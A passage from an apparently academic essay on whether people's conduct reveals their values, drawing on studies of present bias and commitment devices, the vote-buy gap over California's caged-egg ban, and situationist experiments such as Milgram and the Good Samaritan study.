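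Ordinary impatience doesn't have this effect. If β is 1 and δ is 0.5, she again takes the 6 today (6 against 5), but she would have chosen it the day before as well (3 against 2.5). An observer who sees only today's choice can't tell whether she has abandoned a plan or carried one out, and one who sees only the earlier choice of the 10 will mistake a present-biased person for a patient one. An observer who sees both choices can tell these cases apart, but the present-biased person's choices rank the same two pleasures in opposite orders, and the formula doesn't determine which ranking is her preference.

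In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin looked for such reversals among 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines. They asked people to choose between a hypothetical 200 pesos now and a larger sum, such as 300, in a month, and between the same sums in six and seven months. About 27.5% of people were more patient about the distant choice, as present bias predicts, but 19.8% were less patient about it. The researchers think the second pattern is mostly noise. If so, noise probably accounts for some of the first pattern too, and a single reversal in a survey is poor evidence that someone is weak-willed.

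### Paying to restrict oneself

The bank then offered 710 of these people, chosen at random, a savings account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or savings target of their choice. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so it added only the restriction. Of the 710, 202 (28%) opened one. Women whose answers had shown present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one than other women, though this estimate is imprecise. Men showed no clear difference. After a year, average savings in the group assigned to receive the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group, a difference equal to about four-fifths of the assigned group's starting savings.

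These results fit weakness better than a secret preference for spending. Clients who regretted the restriction could also have withdrawn their money once their chosen date arrived, but of the 110 accounts that reached that date during the year, clients left the money in all but one. However, half of all accounts never held more than the minimum opening deposit, so some clients may have forgotten about them. Others may have wanted to protect their money from relatives rather than from themselves. Ashraf and colleagues found that married women were no more likely than single women to sign up, which is evidence against protection from husbands as the main reason, but not against protection from parents or cousins.

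Demands from relatives are a less plausible reason to sign a contract to stop smoking. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank and recruited 2,000 smokers on the street. The bank offered 781 of them an account where they could deposit their own money for six months. They got the money back if they then passed a urine test for nicotine, and otherwise the bank gave it to charity. Only 83 people (11%) signed up. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over those six months, and 66% failed the test. Even so, smokers offered the account were 3 to 6 percentage points more likely than a control group to pass a surprise test at 12 months, when no deposits were at stake.

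Someone who secretly wanted to keep smoking could have declined the contract without penalty. Signing it is therefore decent evidence that a person really wanted to quit, especially if they kept making deposits. It is weaker evidence for the many who opened the account with the minimum of about a dollar and soon stopped depositing.

Smokers who decline the contract don't necessarily have a hidden preference for smoking. Of those offered it, 73% said they wanted to quit at some point in their lives, but only 18% wanted to quit now. Someone who plans to quit in a few years can openly say so and still turn down a contract that starts today. Others may decline because they expect to break the contract. In John's field experiment *When Commitment Fails*, people on low incomes chose their own savings plans and their own penalties for missing payments, and 55% defaulted and lost money. John's working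 paper suggests that people who are only partly aware of their self-control problems sign weak contracts and break them, while those who are fully aware are more cautious about signing. The smokers with the weakest self-control may therefore be among those who decline.

Giné and colleagues also tried to make the harm vivid by offering 603 other smokers pocket cards with pictures such as a blackened lung or a premature baby. They found no significant effect on quitting. This is weak evidence that the smokers had already weighed the harm, because a year later fewer than half remembered the cards and knew where they were, and only about one in twenty still used them. Even a picture that nobody could ignore would test only for the kind of weakness in which temptation stops smokers from thinking about the harm. Smokers can also be weak-willed while looking at the picture and agreeing that the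 harm is horrible.

### Error and politeness

Some people accept restrictions they have no use for, so high take-up does not necessarily show a strong demand for self-control. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) asked 1,248 gym members to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. About half (49%) chose the conditional payment, although the condition could only lose them money. The researchers also offered $80 on condition that people came *less* often than some limit, and between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the limit. According to a later abstract of the paper, about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less.

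Few people need a contract to help them stay away from a gym. Carrera and colleagues suggest that some participants misjudged what the contracts were worth, and that others liked saying yes or felt some pressure to. Such mistakes make any unpopular offer look more popular than it is. If 5% of people really want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, 14% will accept it.

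The researchers prefer a measure in which random mistakes tend to cancel out. They asked how much people would pay for a reward of $1 per gym visit. Participants expected to make about 13 visits with this reward, so it should have been worth about $13 to them, but on average they valued it at $18.30. The extra $5 is plausibly what they would pay to get themselves to go, which someone who privately preferred not to go would have no reason to pay.

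Carrera and colleagues used data like these to estimate an average β of 0.55, close to the figure in the worked example. People behaved as if they believed their own β was 0.84, so they recognized only part of their present bias. Without any reward, they forecast 11.5 visits in four weeks but made 7.2.

### Phones

The best evidence of lasting demand for restrictions comes from a study of phone use. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recorded how much about 2,000 American adults used web browsers and five apps, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and which they usually couldn't override on the spot. Although they weren't paid to, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the end of the study. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

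Politeness is a weaker explanation here than at the gym, because people kept their limits for weeks and could have loosened them on any day. People who had said they wanted to cut down were also more likely to use the limits. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had less effect on its own.

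A separate treatment tested for habit. For three weeks the researchers paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. Four to six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group. If using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow, each lapse makes later ones more likely. The researchers put both effects into a model and concluded that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. More than half of that estimate comes from the model rather than directly from the effect of the limits. The estimate is also based on volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, who were not typical of Americans.

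The effect varies widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary by the same researchers, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. When one person says "I waste so much time on this thing", she may be describing a daily failure of self-control or just making conversation, and the 31% average can't be used to tell which. People who use an app more than they would like may still benefit a lot from it.

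### Desires from hour to hour

Apps and cigarettes are notorious temptations, so evidence about them may exaggerate how often people act against their own goals. *Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) followed 205 adults, most of them students, in and around Würzburg, Germany, for a week. A device signaled them seven times a day, and each time they reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, whether it conflicted with their goals, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

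They reported 7,827 desires, of which 47% conflicted at least slightly with some goal. People tried to resist 42% of all desires. They acted on 17% of the desires they tried to resist and 70% of the rest. So they tried to resist but gave in to about 7% of their desires, or roughly one in seven of those they acted on. These are the clearest candidates for weakness of will, though the count leaves out anyone who gives in without a struggle, like Austin with his ice cream.

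Alcohol provides an unusually direct test. Among people who had drunk a lot, resistance barely worked, since they acted on 55% of the desires they resisted and 66% of those they didn't. They also reported feeling more conflict, whereas one might expect less if drink merely released what they had wanted to do all along. Such episodes were rare in the data, and people were describing their own state of mind while drunk, but the pattern fits weakened self-control better than a preference they hadn't admitted.

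Hofmann and colleagues also found that people who scored high on a self-control questionnaire were no better than others at resisting a desire once they tried. But the high scorers reported fewer conflicts. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) also emphasizes this finding. Perhaps these people arrange their lives to avoid temptation. An observer therefore shouldn't take the absence of struggle as a sign that someone doesn't care, because a woman who never fights the urge to eat biscuits may have stopped buying them.

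### Could one stable preference explain all this?

One reply from defenders of revealed preference is that addiction can be rational, as Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988. In their model, a smoker takes into account that smoking today will increase her desire to smoke tomorrow. She continues because, given her existing habit, she expects to be better off smoking than quitting. She can sincerely wish she had never started, much as a man can wish he had bought a cheaper house and still be right not to move. On this view, lasting regret doesn't show that she is weak-willed.

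But a rational addict has no reason to restrict her own future choices, so she has no use for phone limits or a contract with a bank. She should also react to changes before they happen. If she knows using her phone will cost her more in three weeks, she should start cutting down now, so that she wants it less by then. Allcott and colleagues told people about the payments three weeks in advance. Before the payments began, people cut their use by only 12% of what the model predicts for those who fully plan for their habits, and possibly not at all, although they correctly predicted how the habit would work.

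The other reply, from Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in 2001, accepts that people pay to avoid temptation and treats this as a preference about which options to have. They give each option x two numbers, u(x) for how good it is apart from temptation and v(x) for how tempting it is. The value of having a set of options A is then

max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over everything in A. Suppose abstaining has u = 5 and v = 0, while smoking has u = 1 and v = 6. With a packet on the table, the smoker lights up, because 1 + 6 is more than 5, and her situation is worth 7 − 6 = 1. With no packet in the house, it is worth 5. She will therefore pay to have the packet removed and smoke if it stays, and a single unchanging preference explains both.

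If smoking tempts her less, with v = 3, she abstains even with the packet there, but resisting lowers the value of her situation from 5 to 2, so she would still pay to have the packet removed. In the basic present-bias model, by contrast, a person pays to remove only the temptations she expects to give in to. An experiment could therefore tell the two theories apart by testing whether people pay to remove temptations they reliably resist. Ashraf and colleagues accept that their savings accounts fit either theory.

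Gul and Pesendorfer's theory preserves the idea that choices reveal preferences, but it doesn't support the charge that the smoker is hiding a preference. If she would pay to keep cigarettes out of the house, she is telling the truth when she says she would be better off without them.

### The planner and the smoker

Even if the evidence shows that someone plans one thing and does another, calling this a failure of self-control assumes that the plan, rather than the conduct, reflects what the person values. Carrera and colleagues make this assumption openly. They estimate that a gym visit brings $9.66 in later benefits and that people give those benefits a weight of only 0.55 when deciding whether to go. They count the neglected part, about $4.39, as harm that people do to themselves.

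There is a case for treating the smoker's plan as better evidence of what she values than her conduct on Friday. On Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, she wants to abstain on Friday. She changes her mind only when Friday comes, and even then she wants to abstain on Saturday. She also makes her plan in something closer to what Watson called a cool moment.

But someone making a plan doesn't yet have to exercise or sit through a craving, so ambitious plans are easy to make. She also knows less, since she can't tell on Monday how tired she will be on Friday evening. Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who signed up to visit the gym more often lost between $8 and $19 on average, mostly because many missed their targets. Concern about what the neighbors think may also influence people's plans more than their actions. Bernheim and Rangel would let economists set aside choices that people make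 under misleading conditions. A cigarette within reach might count as such a condition, but it may also remind a smoker how much she enjoys smoking, which she tends to forget when making plans.

It may help to ask how people feel after following the plan for a while. Allcott and colleagues paid phone users to cut down, and those users reported slightly higher well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better, but their happiness and satisfaction with life did not detectably change. That favors the planner a little. If the smoker quit for six months and still missed her cigarettes every evening, that would be some evidence against the planner.

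## When does conduct show constraints and not values?

Many people fail to act on their values without being tempted by anything. A woman may think that everyone should donate their organs but never have registered as a donor. To register, she has to find a form, think about her own death and post a card. Her inaction is evidence that she didn't care enough to take these steps, but she may still care about organ donation.

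In 1963, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a theory of attitudes in which people reveal how much they care about a goal by how many obstacles they overcome for it. Someone who cares a little about the environment recycles paper, someone who cares more also cycles to work, and someone who cares a great deal does without a car. On this view, a man who recycles but drives is no more inconsistent than a student who can add but can't do calculus. He would be inconsistent if he gave up his car but couldn't be bothered to recycle.

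### Attitude minus cost

Campbell's version assumed that everyone has a sharp cutoff, doing everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. Florian Kaiser, who revived the idea, replaced the cutoff with a probability. Kaiser, Arnold and Otto (2014), in *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily*, give the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

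p is the probability that a person does something, θ is the strength of her attitude, and δ is the difficulty of the act, which includes effort, time, money and other people's disapproval. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of her chance of acting to her chance of not acting. If her attitude is 1 and the act's difficulty is −1, the difference is 2 and she acts about 88% of the time. A negative difficulty means the act is relatively easy on this scale. If the difficulty is 3, the difference is −2 and she acts about 12% of the time.

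| | Cost −1 | Cost 1 | Cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Attitude 3 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

So a person whose attitude never changes may do one thing nearly always and another hardly ever. Comparing people by what they do can also mislead. As the table shows, two people can each act 88% of the time even though one cares much more than the other, because acting is harder for the one who cares more.

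Kaiser and colleagues apply this to organ donation. In countries where people must register to become donors, about 10% do. Where everyone is a donor unless they opt out, about 90% remain donors. Kaiser and colleagues expect that if everyone had to send back a card with an answer, about 30% would agree to donate. The same attitudes could produce all three figures, but an observer who inferred values from conduct alone would conclude that people in opt-out countries care far more about donation.

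### Where do the costs come from?

Researchers usually estimate how hard an act is from how many people do it, then use that difficulty to explain why so few do. Among the ethics professors whom Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed, 60% rated regularly eating mammals' meat as bad and 27% reported eating no mammals. If they all had the same attitude, this method would estimate that giving up such meat is 1.4 units harder than condemning it. But any two percentages yield such a number, so it isn't evidence that difficulty explains the difference.

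A similar worry applies to attitudes, since an attitude inferred from a donation to Greenpeace can't then explain that donation. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, answer that researchers can measure an attitude from one set of responses and use it to predict others. They used 44 opinions and feelings that Americans expressed about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale before the 1984 election to predict how 1,376 of those people later said they had voted. The predictions were right about 87% of the time, compared with 58% for a guess that everyone chose Reagan. This avoids the circularity, but voting for the candidate you like is easy, so the example is a weak test of what people do when acting is difficult.

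The theory is also more than a redescription of behavior, because it could turn out to be false. It requires acts to have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone in a society, and Kaiser and colleagues report that about 95% of people fit this pattern for environmental behavior. Sometimes researchers can also identify what makes an act difficult without inferring it from how few people do it. Only 2% of drivers in Eindhoven switched off their engines at red lights, compared with 41% in Zürich. Swiss traffic lights showed yellow before turning green and Dutch ones didn't, so Dutch drivers had no warning that it was time to restart. The lights explain the gap better than a twentyfold difference in concern for clean air would, although Zürich's drivers may also have cared more.

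A shared order of difficulty doesn't show what makes each behavior difficult, however. Most people find it harder to give up meat than to recycle, partly because they like meat. The obstacle is a constraint if a man can't afford anything else, but if he enjoys steak, it is something else he cares about. Kaiser's formula counts both as difficulty, so it can measure how strongly someone cares about the environment relative to everything that gets in the way, but it can't separate constraints from rival values.

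Kaiser and Brüggemann (2025), in *Uncovering the relevance of reasons for behavior*, point out that people do the same thing for different reasons. One woman cycles to protect the environment, another cycles to save money, and a third cares about the environment but can't cycle because of a bad knee. Environmental concern will explain little of the difference between cyclists and drivers, even if it matters a lot to some of them. They propose checking instead whether a reason is present when people act and absent when they don't. When they reanalyzed two earlier data sets, environmental concern met both conditions, and did so more clearly when they set the standard for each person separately. This is a good reason not to dismiss a value because it correlates weakly with conduct. But a reason can be present without motivating the act, since the woman who cycles to save money may also care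 about the environment.

*Psychological barriers moderate the attitude-behavior gap for climate change* describes a rival to Kaiser's view, the low-cost hypothesis, which holds that attitudes influence conduct less as acts become more demanding. If so, demanding acts are poor evidence of what people value, whereas Campbell considered them the most informative. Kaiser and colleagues cite pooled data from 3,338 people in which environmental attitudes correlated with behavior at .54 regardless of difficulty, excluding acts that almost everyone or almost nobody did. Those extremes may explain part of the disagreement. In Kaiser's formula, raising an attitude from 1 to 3 adds 38 percentage points to the chance of an act with a difficulty of 3, but only 10 points if the difficulty is 5.

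### Caged eggs

In November 2018, about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which among other things banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Shops already sold cage-free eggs for roughly a dollar more per dozen, but most shoppers didn't buy them. *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare* (Woolley, 2026) puts the market share of cage-free eggs at 25%. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) puts it at about 15%, using a different sample of shops.

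Many researchers describe such cases by distinguishing between people's roles as citizens and as consumers. People act as citizens when they vote, join associations and form opinions about how society should treat animals, and as consumers when they decide what to buy. *Understanding the consumer-citizen gap in Chinese public attitudes toward farm animal welfare* cites a survey in Britain and six other countries in which 73% of people expressed an interest in animal welfare but only 39% considered it when buying meat. The distinction is a convenient label for this gap but doesn't explain it.

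The voters and the shoppers may have been different people, since vegans vote but don't buy eggs. *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) tested this by having the same people do both, with real food and real money. In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Lusk explains that participants could buy a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for everyone in their group, and if the ban passed, they chose again from what was left. In the control condition, about 80% of those who had chosen the cheaper cookie voted to ban it.

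### One set of values, two questions

Economists can explain this by treating hen welfare as a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it, no matter who pays. A shopper who pays extra for cage-free eggs helps only the few hens that lay for her, whereas a ban helps every hen whose eggs are sold in the state.

Vukina and colleagues put this into a simple model. Let λ be the dollar value a shopper places on one fewer carton coming from caged hens, and let N be the number of other shoppers who buy such cartons. She buys cage-free eggs if λ is more than the extra price, and supports a ban if λ × (N + 1) is. Suppose cage-free eggs cost $1 more, λ is one cent and N is 1,000. Buying them herself would cost her $1 for a change she values at one cent. A ban would also cost her $1, but for a change she values at $10.01. She therefore buys caged eggs and votes to ban them, even though her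 values are the same in both cases.

In a state with millions of shoppers, N is so large that anyone who cares about hens at all should support the ban. The model therefore implies that everyone who voted no was indifferent to hens, but some probably disliked the regulation or worried about what poorer families would pay.

To test the model, Vukina and colleagues compared 18,837 voting precincts. On average, the share of yes votes exceeded the share of cage-free eggs by 47 percentage points. The gap tended to be wider where the premium for cage-free eggs was higher, as the model predicts. But a higher premium discourages people from buying cage-free eggs whatever their reasons for voting, so other explanations predict much the same pattern. The model also predicts a wider gap in a larger electorate, but the researchers couldn't test this with a single statewide vote.

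Woolley estimates how much the collective benefit was worth to voters. Sales records from 2018 suggest that the typical shopper would pay only 11 cents more per dozen for cage-free eggs. Woolley compares how each of 19,061 precincts voted with how much the law would cost buyers of ordinary eggs there, and finds that the median voter valued the law at about $20 a year. Only $2.60 of this was for the eggs themselves, and roughly $17 was for benefits that a lone shopper can't secure.

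Switching to cage-free eggs costs a person about the same whether she switches alone or because the law makes everyone switch. Californians each eat around 25 dozen eggs a year, so at a premium of a dollar a dozen, she pays about $25 more a year in either case. But more hens benefit when everyone switches.

These estimates depend on a statistical correction. In a simple comparison, precincts where the law would cost more were no less likely to support it, perhaps because people who like expensive food also tend to care about hens. Woolley therefore used only the cost differences that came from supermarket chains' stocking policies, and found that higher costs reduced support. The model's prediction that 64% of Californians would benefit on balance is close to the actual vote, but this is limited support for the model because Woolley fitted it to the precincts' votes.

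The $17 is also what remains after subtracting the value of the eggs from the value that the votes imply. It includes anything else that influenced how people voted, and Woolley doesn't claim to know how much of it is altruism and how much is the warm glow of doing a good deed.

### Other explanations

People may vote to express themselves. One vote among millions almost never decides the result, so voting yes lets a man feel that he is on the side of the hens and costs him almost nothing, even if the law would be expensive for him. In Kaiser's terms, his vote is a low-cost act, closer to a survey answer than to a purchase. Woolley's results are some evidence against this, because support fell where the law would cost more, and a man who votes only to express his concern for hens has little reason to care about that cost.

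The cookie experiment tested both explanations by putting people in groups of about five or fifty. In a larger group, a ban affects more eggs and a single vote is less likely to decide the outcome, so both explanations predict a wider gap between voting and buying. Paul and colleagues found little evidence for either explanation, and the gap was wider in the small groups.

The public-good model can explain some gap even in a group of five. If the other four choose the cheaper cookie, a ban is worthwhile for anyone who would pay more than a fifth of the extra price to avoid using one cookie's worth of eggs from caged hens. The model can't explain why the gap would shrink as the group grew. But fifty cookies contain few eggs, and a participant may not have felt that a ban for fifty people did noticeably more good than one for five. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about why people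 vote as they do in a laboratory than about why Californians approved Proposition 12.

Ignorance explains part of the gap. Some shoppers may believe that they are buying cage-free eggs, especially when the eggs are an ingredient. But even when the researchers told participants clearly which eggs were in each cookie, the share who voted for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share of purchases made with cage-free eggs. Voters may also not have known what the law would cost them, although according to Woolley the official guide sent to every registered voter mentioned a 30% price increase.

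The remaining possibility is that people's preferences are unstable, so that they are more public-minded when they vote and more selfish when they shop. Lusk and his coauthors end with this explanation because the others didn't account for their results, and they admit that it is "perhaps not intellectually satisfying". It would be more convincing if it had passed a test of its own. One test, suggested by Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, is to show people their purchase beside their vote and ask whether they want to change either. A woman who says she should have bought the cage-free eggs regards her purchase as a lapse. If she says she is happy to pay more once everyone else does, she has one stable set of values and wants to keep both choices.

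The public-good explanation seems the most likely main explanation for the gap in California. It doesn't require people's values to change between the shop and the polling station, and it fits the evidence that voters took the cost into account. But nobody has shown how much of the gap it explains, and the cookie experiment is a reason for caution.

### A vote is also a choice

Someone who thinks that conduct reveals values might dismiss the vote. *The Supply Chain's Role in Improving Animal Welfare* warns that unless citizens are willing to support farmers who meet higher standards, their votes may be "nothing more than cheap talk". Lusk's results give this view some support. Between 22% and 43% of the people who had bought a cookie before the ban bought nothing after it, depending on the version of the experiment. Some of them had presumably voted against the ban, but others may have voted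 for a price that they then didn't want to pay.

Vukina and colleagues reply that votes are actual choices too. Proposition 12 became law, and its supporters have to live with it. In a group of five people choosing snacks, a vote has a real chance of deciding what everyone can buy. The vote-buy gap is therefore largely a gap between two kinds of conduct, and revealed preference theory alone doesn't determine which is the better guide to what people value.

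A purchase or a vote limits what we can reasonably believe about a person's values. If a shopper knowingly passes over cage-free eggs that cost a dollar more, she either can't spare the dollar or values the welfare of the hens that laid that carton at less than a dollar. If she also votes to ban eggs from caged hens after considering what the ban will cost her, she probably cares at least somewhat about hens. Someone who saw only her receipts would miss this, while someone who saw only her ballot might expect her to buy cage-free eggs without a ban.

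### When the constraint is other people

The egg shopper can help a few hens by herself, but someone who wants to quit a social network may be worse off if she quits alone. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a 2023 paper on American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. On average, students wanted $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks, and $47 to deactivate Instagram, if other students stayed on. But users were willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

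A record of how these students spent their time would suggest that they were glad to have the apps, but it would show only that they preferred being on TikTok while their friends were there. Lack of self-control may add to the hours people spend on their phones, but it isn't needed to explain this result. A student with perfect self-control could still use an app every day because she would miss too much if she alone gave it up. She resembles Guala's Tony, who gives nothing toward the Christmas fair because he expects nobody else to give. The experiment lasted four weeks and involved only students, so it doesn't establish that most users everywhere would prefer a world without these apps.

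Some people want others to behave better without being caught in such a trap themselves. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports surveys of Americans. Most respondents thought a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger if this would save ten pedestrians, and they wanted other people to buy cars like that. But they preferred a car for themselves that would always protect its passengers.

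Respondents were reluctant to support a law requiring everyone to buy the self-sacrificing car, and said they would be much less likely to buy a self-driving car if it passed. If they had only been unwilling to take the risk alone, such a law should have solved the problem. They seem to have wanted an exemption, unlike the Californians, who voted for a rule that would bind them too, and the students, who would have paid for one.

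Other people's behavior is therefore a poor excuse for the car buyers, but they may still be sincere. Nobody in the surveys bought a car, and they imagined sacrificing their own life or a passenger's. A person can believe that it would be better for the car to save the ten pedestrians and still be unwilling to make that sacrifice.

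## Does conduct show a person's character or the situation?

People would admit to weighing a dollar on a dozen eggs or the risk of dying in a self-driving car. But psychologists have reported that conduct also changes with things hardly anyone would give as a reason, such as finding a coin. Situationism is the view that features of the situation explain conduct better than broad character traits do. If situationism is right, seeing a stranger hurry past a man in need is weak evidence of whether the stranger cares about other people, since most passers-by might have done the same.

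### Honesty from one test to the next

In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May described giving thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child might mark his own test with the answer key in front of him, find loose change in an empty classroom, or have the chance to lie to keep another child out of trouble. A child's behavior on one kind of test was a poor guide to his behavior on another, with an average correlation of .23.

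Most people expect far more consistency. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, cites a study in which people guessed how often the more honest of two people on one occasion would also be more honest on the next. Their typical guess was about 80% of the time, which implies a correlation of about .81. A correlation of .23 implies less than 60%.

Roger Burton reanalyzed some of the children's results in 1963 and found a modest general tendency toward honesty, along with a lot of variation between tasks. The children were much more consistent when they faced the same temptation twice. A child who copied from an answer key was likely to do it again months later.

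### A dime, a deadline and an order

Alice Isen and Paula Levin (1972) left a dime in the coin return of shopping mall phone booths for some callers but not others. As each caller came out, a woman dropped a folder of papers in their path. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 helped her, but only one of the other 25 did.

The dime study is the least secure of the classic studies. It involved only 41 people, and when another team repeated it in 1974, finding a dime made no difference. Levin and Isen also reported in 1975 that finding a dime made people more likely to mail a letter that someone seemed to have left behind. Weyant and Clark tried that version a year later and did not get the same result, according to FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in a catalog of replications.

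The broader idea that good moods make people helpful has better support. Miller (2010), in *Character Traits, Social Psychology and Impediments to Helping Behavior*, cites a study in which 45% to 61% of shoppers helped after passing shops that smelled of fresh baking, compared with 12.5% to 25% near places such as clothing stores. But the shoppers chose their own routes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

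In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Among students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late.

Some of the students were going to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger. They helped more often than the others (53% against 29%), but the difference could be due to chance. Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975 that an experiment this small couldn't show that the parable had no effect.

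In a 1978 follow-up by Batson and colleagues, hurried students mostly stopped to help if they thought the experimenter could manage without them, and mostly walked on if they thought he was relying on them. A student who hurries past may therefore be failing one person in order to keep a commitment to another.

Stanley Milgram put people under much heavier pressure in the early 1960s. A scientist told each participant to give a man in another room a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer. The man was an actor and received no shocks, but he demanded to be let out and later screamed. In the version that philosophers usually cite, 65% of the 40 participants continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. Doris reports that people who only heard about the experiment thought they would stop at about 150 volts, and none expected to go beyond 300.

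That version was one of the more extreme. In 2014, Nick Haslam and colleagues combined the results of 21 versions and found that 44% of participants continued to the highest shock level. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues analyzed an unpublished questionnaire from Milgram's archive and found that participants who firmly believed the shocks were painful were more likely to stop. Some of the obedience may therefore have come from people who suspected a trick.

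Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009. To protect his participants, he ended it just after 150 volts, when the man first demands to be released. In Milgram's version, 79% of those who passed that point went on to the end. Burger found that 70% of his 40 participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. This confirms that most people will carry on after the man's first demand to be released, but it can't show how many would still go to 450 volts.

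### Bystanders

Even a stranger who does nothing can affect whether people help someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes a 1969 experiment in which people heard a crash in the next room, followed by a woman's cries of pain. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who didn't react.

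Victims in public places seem to get help more often than this suggests. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?* (2020), studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 91% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim. The odds that somebody would step in rose by about 10% with each additional bystander.

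The footage doesn't contradict the experiment. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and just under four intervened, so roughly three quarters did nothing. The researchers also counted calming gestures as intervention and friends of the people fighting as bystanders. The footage is good evidence that victims usually get some help, but not that a typical stranger will provide it.

The bystanders in each clip saw the same fight, but some acted and others didn't. Where they stood and whom they knew probably explain part of the difference, and how much they cared may explain some of it too.

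### The case against broad traits

Two philosophers, Gilbert Harman and John Doris, used such experiments to argue that most people lack the character traits that others attribute to them. Harman first made the case in 1999, and Doris developed it in his book *Lack of Character* (2002). They concentrated on compassion, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A compassionate person reliably helps in many kinds of situation, including ones that make helping difficult.
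2. If most people were compassionate, careful experiments would find most people behaving like this.
3. In the experiments, a dime, a few minutes' delay or a passive stranger can determine whether most people help.
4. So most people aren't compassionate in this sense.
5. Other virtues and vices probably fare no better.

The conclusion is about most people, so it allows for a few saints. It also allows for local traits, which are tied to one kind of situation. Doris accepts, for example, that someone might reliably be honest in tests or pick up dropped papers after finding a dime.

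Harman attributed the common belief in broad traits to the fundamental attribution error, psychologists' term for blaming or crediting a person's character for what the situation brought about. Steve Clarke (2006), in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, doubts that this error is as widespread in ordinary life as laboratory studies suggest. Harman later became more cautious, writing in *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009) that psychology doesn't demonstrate that there are no such traits, but does undermine confidence that they obviously exist.

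Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because most of the experiments observed each person only once. If being late makes every seminarian less helpful by the same amount, far fewer will stop, but those who care most about strangers will still be the most likely to. To test whether people are consistent, researchers have to observe the same people in different situations, as Hartshorne and May did. Their correlation of .23 is therefore better evidence against broad traits than Milgram's 65% obedience rate.

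The effects of situations are also weaker than the percentages make them seem. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that several famous effects, including that of being late, amounted to correlations of about .4. By the usual measure, a correlation of that size accounts for about 16% of the variation in what people did.

Even if all five steps are sound, they concern virtues, which are supposed to withstand pressure, and on most accounts valuing something is less demanding. Doris imagines that you have long been flirting with a colleague, who invites you to dinner while your spouse is away. A person who has learned from the experiments will decline. "You do not doubt that you sincerely value fidelity," Doris writes, but you do doubt that you will act on it after some wine. Watson, who identifies a person's values by what they would calmly defend, could agree that you value fidelity.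 Schwitzgebel might say that someone whose fidelity depends on avoiding dinner invitations only "kind of" values it.

### One act and many

One act is a noisy measure of a person, much as one exam question is a noisy measure of what a student knows. In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that people look inconsistent mainly because researchers compare single acts, and that averages over many acts are far more stable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the effect. If single acts correlate with each other at r, then the averages of two sets of n acts correlate at

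nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = .2 and n = 25, this is 5/5.8, or about .86. The table gives other values for r = .2. The third column shows the chance that whichever of two people scores higher on one set of acts also scores higher on the other, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Acts averaged | Correlation with an equal number of other acts | Chance that the higher scorer stays higher | Correlation with one further act |
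|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | 56% | .20 |
| 5 | .56 | 69% | .33 |
| 10 | .71 | 75% | .38 |
| 25 | .86 | 83% | .42 |

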